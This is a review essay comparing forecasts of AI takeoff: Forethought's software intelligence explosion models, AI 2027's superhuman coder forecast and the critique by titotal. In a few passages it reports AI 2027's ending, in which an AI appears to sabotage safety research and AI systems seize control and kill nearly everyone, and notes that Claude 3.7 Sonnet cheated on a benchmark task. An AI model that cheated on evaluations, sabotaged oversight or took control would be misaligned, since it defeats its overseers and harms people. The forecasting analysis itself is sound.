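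A high r is not a complete answer, because if experiments are scarce and nothing can replace them, adding labour stops helping whatever r was at the start. The stronger part of their reply is that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one. In their survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median estimate was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median people.

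That is a small sample of guesses, and the figure of 0.7 comes from factories. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is poor and that AI research could be unusual, so their conclusion that an explosion is unlikely rests mostly on how other industries behave.

The AI Futures Project has since moved partway towards their view. In December 2025 it pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by about three to five years, largely because it had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before full automation. It still considers a rapid takeoff possible after that point.

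### Which work AI automates first

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before other jobs. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the 14 tasks that American occupational data list for medical scientists, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all this, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

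Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that research requires broad abilities, but expect AI companies to automate their own research early because the companies have a strong incentive, the data are easy to obtain, and the work is mostly cognitive. They add that coding has so far been among the jobs most exposed to automation. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* goes further and predicts a year or two in which companies neglect skills unrelated to AI research, so that teachers and novelists experience automation later and more abruptly than researchers do.

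The medical example is a poor guide to AI research, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers and do not prepare tissue samples. The argument still applies to long projects and coordination with other people, since skill at coding may reveal little about ability in either. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* makes the related point that forecasting in general relies heavily on trends in whatever is easy to measure.

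Doing a researcher's tasks is also different from doing the whole job. About a year after GATE came out, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gave one researcher's forecasts of when AI could do parts of his work, including rebuilding GATE's web interface. He gave AI even odds of being able to do one of these tasks by mid-2028, but did not take his forecasts to mean that he would lose his job by early 2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the better argument about where AI companies will direct their efforts, but when AI will be able to do all of AI research remains uncertain.

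### Where value and speed meet

AI research feeds back into AI itself, so a low research share of economic value does not imply slow AI progress. Companies usually capture only part of the benefit of their research, but an AI company can capture more of it when it improves its own training methods, because it can use the improvements at once and keep them secret for a while.

Investment connects the two questions. If progress depends on ever more experiment compute, broad automation helps set the pace of progress, as it does in GATE, because AI doing ordinary work would earn most of the money for the chips. The AI Futures Project allows for a similar effect. Its model leaves out automation of chip production and of the wider economy, but Lifland shortens his own takeoff forecast partly to make up for this.

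Both sides expect AI to become very capable. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a co-author wrote that AI would eventually match or exceed people in virtually every domain, and that this did not contradict the essay's thesis. Erdil and Barnett think economic growth could become ten times faster than today, or more. But they expect several waves of job losses first, visible to nearly everyone, whereas a takeoff driven by research could begin inside one company before most workplaces had changed much.

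## Forethought's 2025 models of a software intelligence explosion

A takeoff that began inside one company could be a software intelligence explosion, and Forethought published two reports on that possibility in 2025. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates r, the return to research, from past software progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates how far the acceleration would go before software approached its limits.

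### Estimating r from past software progress

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, r is 2. Most of the estimates Eth and Davidson use come from Erdil and colleagues, who fitted the growth law to several fields with a more elaborate statistical method. Eth and Davidson estimated r for algorithms in general themselves.

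| Field | Central estimate of r | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Covers the cost of training systems, not of running them |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | Covers the data needed, not the compute |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | The programs did not use deep learning |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 | Does not typically use deep learning |
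| Boolean satisfiability (solving logic problems) | 3.5 | Does not typically use deep learning |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Very rough measure of research effort |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. The 90 per cent range for its r is 0.8 to 2.4, so r could be below 1 even in this field. They add that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI put r for language models at least as high as for image recognition.

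For algorithms in general, they compare a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year on large problems with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt".

Estimates of r depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. For image recognition, the count covers everyone who published on both computer vision and deep learning. Efficiency doubled about every nine months, so an r of 1.4 implies that this group doubled roughly every 13 months. In 2023 Davidson had used a growth rate of 19 per cent a year for all computer vision researchers, which means their number doubled every four years. Dividing the same efficiency gains by that slower growth would give an r above 5.

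### Why more data may not settle it

Erdil and colleagues had much more data on the productivity of the American economy, with yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. But productivity and the number of researchers both rose and were closely correlated (0.974), so the 67 years of data provide only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

Their ratio, r, is easier to estimate. It is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, but this assumes that more research raises productivity at all. When Erdil and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, six of 100 samples implied that more research slowed progress. With those samples included, the standard error of r becomes effectively infinite.

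The difficulty of separating λ from β matters for takeoff forecasts even when r is fairly well known, because the speed of any acceleration also depends on the individual values of λ and β.

Software efficiency is also hard to measure as a single number. A new algorithm may save far more compute in a large system than in a small one, and the compute needed to pass a narrow test can fall sharply while the amount needed for a broader one barely changes. Progress can come in jumps, which a model that assumes smooth progress can misrepresent. The chess program Stockfish, for example, improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added neural networks.

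### From past progress to automated research

Eth and Davidson adjust the historical figures upwards because most of them measure only how much less compute a given result needs. Companies also improve AI systems after the main training run, such as by fine-tuning them or giving them better prompts and tools. Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold gain from better training algorithms. The two gains multiply, so Eth and Davidson allow r to be up to twice as high. Doubling r is generous if research on post-training, a young field, grew faster than research on training algorithms.

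Forethought allows for perhaps another doubling because AI systems gain new abilities as well as getting cheaper. To put both on one scale, it counts a new ability as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. With these adjustments, its best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year and may have made the easy discoveries at each new scale.

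The image recognition estimate of 1.4 falls to 0.7 if the only adjustment is halving it for fixed compute. With the upward adjustments for post-training and new abilities both at full strength, it ends up at 2.8. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends more on the weight given to those two adjustments than on the data, and nobody has measured either effect well.

Even an r above 1 must fall as software approaches its physical limits, but Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should lie just above the first AI that can automate research. Like GATE, they compare training with the brain. The largest training runs of early 2025 already used about 100 times as many operations as a brain performs by adulthood, and they expect the first AI that can automate research to need far more, which should leave room for many doublings. They add that an explosion is more likely if full automation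 comes early, because researchers will have used up fewer of the available improvements.

They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that hardware stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows the process. In 2023 Davidson had put it at 65 per cent.

### The jump in speed at full automation

Davidson argued in 2023 that progress could be very fast after full automation even with r below 1, because so many AI systems could start doing research at once. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years.

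Forethought estimates that software efficiency currently doubles about every six months. This is between the doubling times for the efficiency of training language models (eight months) and of running them (under four months). It guesses that the doubling time could fall to a month or two with large numbers of AI systems doing research. When it counts new abilities as well as efficiency, it uses one month as an illustration.

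If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in ten months, which Forethought considers roughly comparable to recent yearly progress from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

The jump could be much smaller at first. The earliest AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this ratio to fall quickly, and AI would already be much better than people at many of the easier research tasks.

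### Simulating the size of the explosion

An r above 1 says nothing about how long the acceleration lasts. Davidson and Houlden therefore ran many simulations of software progress after full automation, with the stock of chips held constant. They defined full automation as AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Each simulation draws three main quantities at random:

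- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when this AI starts work. It ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, r, starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falls as software approaches its limits.
- The distance to those limits is between six and 16 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. A year of progress here means what better software and more compute together have recently achieved in a year. They attribute about half of that to software, so three years of overall progress without new chips requires about six years' worth of software progress.

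A simplified example, with values near the middle of their ranges, shows how the three quantities interact. Suppose software doubled every six months before full automation and the initial speed-up is a factor of 8, so the first doubling takes 23 days. Suppose also that r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or 33 doublings. For simplicity, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, and AI researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1).

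| Doubling | r just before it | Length | Time since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 23 days | 3 weeks |
| 6th | 1.02 | 17 days | 3.8 months |
| 12th | 0.80 | 29 days | 8.1 months |
| 15th | 0.69 | 64 days | 12.9 months |

Three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress at the old pace, or 12 doublings, and this run completes them in about eight months. Most of the compression comes from the initial speed-up, because doublings get only about a quarter shorter before r drops below 1. With an initial speed-up of 4 instead of 8, the same 12 doublings would take 16 months.

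The result also depends on the starting value of r and the distance to the limit. If r started at 0.7, the first year would bring between five and six doublings, or about 1.4 years of overall progress. If r started at 1.2 again but the limit were only six orders of magnitude away, the first year would bring 11 doublings, or a little under three years of overall progress.

The distance to the limit matters most for the larger outcome. On these assumptions, ten years of overall progress is 40 doublings, or 12 orders of magnitude, which is beyond the limit in this run. The estimate of that distance also has the weakest evidence behind it. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one author said the estimate came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain, then having others review the results.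 The author accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20 per cent figure may therefore be too low.

### The time needed to retrain

The simulated doublings take weeks, but companies need months to train a leading model. If each generation of AI can design only a somewhat better successor, and each successor needs a long training run, progress might never get as fast as it does in these simulations.

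Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't require a new training run. Companies can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish a run in a third of the time and still train the model with ten times as much effective compute.

If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes 90 per cent as long, the limit is 20 months. But gains that a company uses to shorten training do not make its AI more capable, so r has to stay above 1 while the runs get shorter. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they consider the question open.

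Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His median assumptions imply that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Training must also take half as long for the whole cycle to run twice as fast. A company can use one more doubling in efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, which halves the training time. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

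Retraining has a larger effect when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace of progress would double after one doubling of software without retraining, it would take two doublings with retraining.

Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gave much longer delays. It starts at full automation, with software progress already about ten times as fast as today. Half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training. The table gives the time until capabilities become infinite in the model. These times are meant for comparing scenarios and are not forecasts.

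| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two estimates differ mainly because the 20 per cent figure assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up, whereas in the spreadsheet full automation arrives while training runs are still long. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle if automation comes suddenly. If the first run takes 100 days, Forethought considers an explosion in under ten months unlikely unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

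Both calculations omit factors that could change the results. The 20 per cent estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it treats research and training as separate steps, although researchers can work on new algorithms while a model trains. It also assumes that halving the compute needed for training halves the training time, which may not be true if companies cannot split the work across enough chips. The spreadsheet assumes a company can keep training the same AI. Retraining from scratch, the case in the note's title, could take longer.

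## The AI 2027 scenario and its forecast of the first superhuman coder

Forethought's simulations start when AI can already do all of AI research. AI 2027, published in April 2025, also dates the steps before that point. It tells the story of a fictional AI company, going month by month once it reaches 2027. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Several quantitative forecasts accompany the story, including one of when AI will take over coding.

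AI 2027 has two endings. In October 2027, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be sabotaging safety research. In the "race" ending, it votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the company's AI systems gradually gain control and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and humans stay in charge. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible.

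### How research speeds up in the story

In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and builds its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. The scenario measures this speedup with the progress multiplier, which is the pace of algorithmic progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it. The multiplier takes into account the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress.

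| Date in the story | AI system | Progress multiplier | Role in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems under close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-1, latest version | 2 | The same, with improvements |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches the top experts at designing and running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Does all the coding |
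| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Does most of the research, with some human guidance |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Dominates the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Surpasses every human at AI research |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. These copies raise the multiplier only to 4, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and the company still relies on people for research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Total progress only doubles, because compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

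Agent-4's research is limited instead by the wait for computing power to run experiments, even though its 300,000 copies are better researchers than any human and think at roughly 50 times human speed.

If each multiplier lasted until the next one in the table, 57 months of algorithmic progress would take place in the six months from March to August 2027. In the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence in December.

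### Where the date came from

The scenario's date predates the forecast that supports it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said that work on the scenario began in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do essentially all human work was around 2027. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that companies had barely begun to train it on those. He also couldn't find a benchmark that would remain unsaturated after 2027 if trends continued.

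The coding forecast came late in the project, and changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland described the forecast mainly as an explanation of the authors' reasoning, so it was not a calculation that produced the year 2027.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when the leading company will have a superhuman coder. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also contributed estimates. To meet the definition of a superhuman coder, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5 per cent of its compute. On average, each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

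### Extending the time-horizon trend

The first method extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes.

For the doubling time, Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median of 4.5 months. METR had found about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, with few data points behind the second figure. They gave roughly equal weight to a steady doubling time and to one that shrinks by 10 per cent with each doubling, and about a 10 per cent chance to one that lengthens. (The shrinking version later attracted heavy criticism.)

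They disagreed much more about the horizon required. Lifland's median was ten years of human work, with an 80 per cent range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI able to do six-month projects in a real company would probably be enough, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were unfamiliar with the code. In one comparison, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix problems in METR's software.

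Jurkovic's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was only about a month and a half. He pointed out that the people METR timed would themselves score a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake human coders well before its measured horizon reached years.

The table shows what these central values imply before any speed-up from research automation, counting a work-year as 2,000 hours.

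| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Time at a steady 4.5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |

The method then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

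### Adding up the gaps

The second method starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because AI systems could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

The median person scored 0.66 on RE-Bench after eight hours' work, and the best AI of early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached that level in 2026. Lifland's own 80 per cent range for that date ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

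An AI that saturates RE-Bench would still fall well short of a superhuman coder, because the benchmark's tasks are short, self-contained and automatically scored. The forecasters therefore listed seven gaps between RE-Bench and real work, and estimated how many months each would take to cross at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
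| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the central estimates | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Much of the disagreement between FutureSearch and the other two is about feedback. In a real company, an engineer often starts with a vague request and has to work out what counts as success. FutureSearch's forecasters expected this to be hard for AI because people's goals are unclear and keep changing. Lifland guessed that an AI able to do very long projects would already have most of the necessary skills. But he admitted that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the practical effects had been smaller than he expected.

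Lifland gave this method significantly more weight than the first because it treats the gaps explicitly. That is reasonable, but most of the numbers are guesses. For the feedback gap, for example, he multiplied three guessed ranges together and got a range of 0.8 to 45 months. Only the estimates for task length and for cost and speed have much data behind them, and the cost and speed estimate contained a mistake. Lifland later calculated that correct reasoning would have given him 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data used, instead of about seven months.

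### How research automation shortens the wait

Both methods assume that AI speeds up its own development before it can do all the coding. Jurkovic guessed that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress between 3 and 30 per cent faster. His median estimate of the multiplier for the superhuman coder was 5.5, and Lifland's was 8.5, with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 40. Both medians are higher than the multiplier of 4 that Agent-3 achieves in the story.

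Between the two points, the multiplier rises with the share of the remaining distance that AI has covered. Lifland and Jurkovic meant the gain above 1 to grow exponentially:

m(f) = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1)]^f

Here m₀ is the present multiplier, m₁ is the multiplier at the superhuman coder, and f is the share of the distance covered. Their published code did not subtract 1 and add it back, so it calculated m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^f instead. The two formulas agree at the start and end but differ in between. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5.

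| Share of the distance covered | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The model averages this multiplier with the pace of compute growth, which it sets at 1 until 2029. Overall progress halfway to the superhuman coder should therefore be about 1.4 times as fast as in 2024, but the code made it about twice as fast.

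Lifland's seven gaps would take a total of 42.5 months to cross at the 2024 pace. Ignoring the slowdown in investment and hiring that the model assumes for the end of the decade, AI would cross them in about 28 months under the intended formula and about 22 months under the published code. If the multiplier is 4, as in the story, instead of 8.5, the intended formula gives about 32 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the model's median by about nine months. Removing the research-automation speed-ups from the April code has a larger effect, moving Lifland's median under the second method from December 2028 to March 2031.

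### The medians and the May 2025 revision

The table gives the forecasters' original medians, with 80 per cent ranges in brackets. The forecasts in the last row also account for factors outside the two methods, such as geopolitics and the economy.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | No estimate |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
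| Everything considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland revised the model in May 2025 after criticism. His median forecast moved from August 2027 to February 2029 under the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 under the second.

The largest change was to research automation. The original version raised the multiplier without properly allowing for discoveries becoming harder to find. The revision combined labour and compute into research effort and assumed, as Davidson had, that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress. This change alone delayed the superhuman coder by 13 months under the first method and eight under the second. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast moved mainly for the same reason.

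### The dispute over the title

None of the final medians for the superhuman coder was 2027, yet the scenario has both the superhuman coder and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. Critics therefore found the title odd. They argued that the authors were publicising a date they did not believe, and that if 2027 passed without these events, the warning would be discredited just before people needed it.

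The authors replied that 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, rather than their median. Lifland's forecast had a long tail extending beyond 2050, which made his median years later than his mode. Each author gave the superhuman coder at least a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50 per cent.

In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 during the project, and that the team kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI develops faster than in about four-fifths of the futures they considered.

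AI 2027 disclosed from the beginning that its authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, but someone who knows only the title would reasonably take 2027 for their central forecast. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the AI 2027 website to correct that impression, and one of them had by then conceded that they perhaps should have set the story later. The scenario combines an early superhuman coder with a very fast takeoff, which is less of a coincidence than it looks, because AI 2027 assumes that if the first milestone is easy to reach, the next ones probably will be too.

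## The dispute over AI 2027's accelerating growth curve

AI 2027's coding forecast gives a large weight to the idea that each doubling of AI's time horizon will take less time than the last, even if AI does nothing to speed up research. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, much of it about this assumption. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and later in detail, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, a third party, reviewed the critique in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* and agreed with parts of it.

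### The two curves

The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, at 80 per cent success. If H₀ is the starting horizon and T is the length of the first doubling, the exponential curve is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first n doublings therefore take T + 0.9T + 0.81T and so on, which adds up to 10T × (1 − 0.9^n). Solving for the horizon gives:

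H(t) = H₀ / (1 − t/(10T))^6.6

The sum never exceeds 10T, however many doublings it includes, so the horizon becomes infinite 10T after the start. The forecasters' median for T was 4.5 months, which puts this 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028.

Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential curves a weight of 45 per cent each, while Jurkovic gave the exponential 50 per cent and the superexponential 40 per cent.

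The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach one month of work (167 hours) from three starting points, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months in each case.

| Starting horizon | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4T (3.5 years) | 6.3T (2.4 years) |
| 15 seconds | 15.3T (5.7 years) | 8.0T (3.0 years) |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2T (16.9 years) | 9.9T (3.7 years) |

Starting 60 times lower, at 15 seconds, adds 5.9T on the exponential curve but only 1.7T on the superexponential one.

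These times exclude the research speed-ups that the model applies to every curve. The forecast therefore has two sources of acceleration, and even its "exponential" curve bends upwards in calendar time. titotal found the label misleading, and the AI Futures Project added a note to the forecast to explain it.

### Grounds for expecting shorter doublings

titotal considered the case for the superexponential curve very thin. One argument in the forecast was that AI companies used to wait months before releasing a finished model and now wait much less. titotal pointed out that this implies slower growth, because if the older models were ready long before their release, the real intervals between models were longer than the release dates suggest. Mowshowitz agreed, and the forecasters withdrew the argument.

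The forecast also cited METR's finding that horizons had been doubling faster since 2024. titotal replied that the speed-up might be temporary or a move to a faster exponential, and METR had warned that training AI for long tasks might bring only a one-off gain. The AI Futures Project now agrees that the recent speed-up is weak evidence and relies on two conceptual arguments instead.

One argument for accelerating growth is that longer tasks depend more on skills that carry over between tasks. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which differs from task to task, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly means getting better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Long projects use these skills repeatedly, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many long tasks at once.

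titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can often do a week's job by following instructions, but a year's job usually needs someone with years of experience. Mowshowitz found the skills argument more convincing. He thought that a person who can sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the difficulty of sustaining it for ten, apart from ageing and changes in their life, which do not affect an AI.

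titotal later raised a harder problem. With the median values, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks of ordinary progress. A person who takes on a very long project can study, find a mentor and improve along the way, whereas an AI would typically need new training to improve as much. Five weeks is very little time for that, and the model counts the effect of AI doing research separately.

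The other conceptual argument is that if an AI ever beats people at tasks of every length, time horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially. Such an AI would have an infinite horizon by METR's definition, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. titotal objected that an infinite horizon would literally mean doing a task that takes a person forever.

The AI Futures Project replied that the horizon is measured against people, so an infinite horizon only requires the AI to succeed at least 80 per cent of the time on tasks of any length that people can do. It compared the AI to human coders working 100 times faster. If they had time for 100 independent attempts at a task and could recognise a success, a 2 per cent chance per attempt would give them an 87 per cent chance overall. The project allows that success might eventually fall below 80 per cent on extremely long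 tasks, which would make the horizon finite.

The argument holds if its premises are true, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach several years and only then speed up, which would do little to bring forward the arrival of a superhuman coder. Lifland's intuition is that substantial acceleration begins when horizons are between weeks and months long, but the original curve accelerates from a horizon of 15 minutes onwards.

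He also estimated how hard different doublings would be before working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 per cent less progress than the last. Comparing the second of those steps with the step from one year to four years implied about 30 per cent less. By his estimates, the curve rises too steeply at short horizons relative to long ones.

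In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that acceleration becomes more likely as horizons lengthen, which delayed his median under this method by about five months. titotal considered the delayed acceleration as arbitrary as the original curve. The AI Futures Project, however, now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45 per cent. The skills argument makes some acceleration plausible, but nobody has measured how much easier each doubling becomes, so the 10 per cent figure is a guess.

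### The starting horizon

titotal's most striking objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity at 10T wherever it starts. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon in the published code to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they must be harder for a less capable AI. This shifts the whole curve to the right, so the doubling time at 15 minutes is still 4.5 months. At 15 seconds it would be 8.4 months, and the lower start would add 8.6T, or more than three years, instead of 1.7T.

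Mowshowitz agreed that the experiment revealed a fault, but considered it harmless because every simulation started with a 15-minute horizon. He is right about the published forecast, and shifting the curve is a sensible repair. titotal's complaint that the model treated the starting horizon as exactly known also matters little. Halving it to 7.5 minutes adds less than two months to the forecast on the superexponential curve and 4.5 months on the exponential.

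The forecast is much more sensitive to the 10 per cent figure, also fixed in the original version. At the 2024 pace of progress, the superexponential curve reaches Lifland's ten-year requirement in 4.2 years if each doubling takes 5 per cent less time than the one before, 3.1 years if it takes 10 per cent less, and 1.8 years if it takes 20 per cent less. Lifland treated the figure as uncertain in the May revision, and his median moved by only about a month. But titotal was right that using a single value left out a wide range of possible dates.

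### Running the model backwards

A model of steadily accelerating research also implies how fast research used to be. titotal ran the equations back to 2022 and got a progress multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research at the time. The model also implied that progress had become about two-thirds faster by early 2025, more than double the 30 per cent at the top of Jurkovic's range.

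This led the AI Futures Project to find the coding error described in the previous section. In the corrected version, the multiplier never falls below 1. The project compared the corrected multiplier with six people's estimates of it for past AI systems, including Lifland's and Kokotajlo's, and found a reasonable match. This test is limited because all six had worked with the project or on the original forecast, and nobody had measured the true values.

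titotal also compared the model's past time horizons with METR's data. With both sources of acceleration included, the superexponential curve fitted poorly. Mowshowitz found the mismatch suspicious but thought it mattered less, because the curve was meant to describe something that had barely begun.

Correcting the error makes the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit worse. The AI Futures Project admits that the good fit was largely luck, since it had not run this check before publication. It also gives little weight to the earliest models, because METR tested them on a different set of very short tasks. titotal's objection was correct and had the clearest effect on the forecast, but it is not evidence against the superexponential curve once the code is fixed.

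### The write-up, the code and the graph

For the forecast's other method, the write-up presented an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used that curve. Instead, it used a separate range of dates that each forecaster had entered. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table in the write-up listed those ranges.

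The AI Futures Project replied that the fitted curve had informed the forecasters' judgement, and it rewrote the text to make this clear. It largely agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and removed the step from the later model. Mowshowitz thought it reasonable to start from a calculation and then depart from it, as long as readers are told. He also thought Jurkovic's dates were unreasonably early.

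titotal objected to the fitted curve too, because the forecasters had simply assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0, well above the best human's. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores AI had already reached. The forecasters reasonably rejected that result, since METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. Scores that are still rising cannot show where they will stop, so any ceiling has to come from outside the data.

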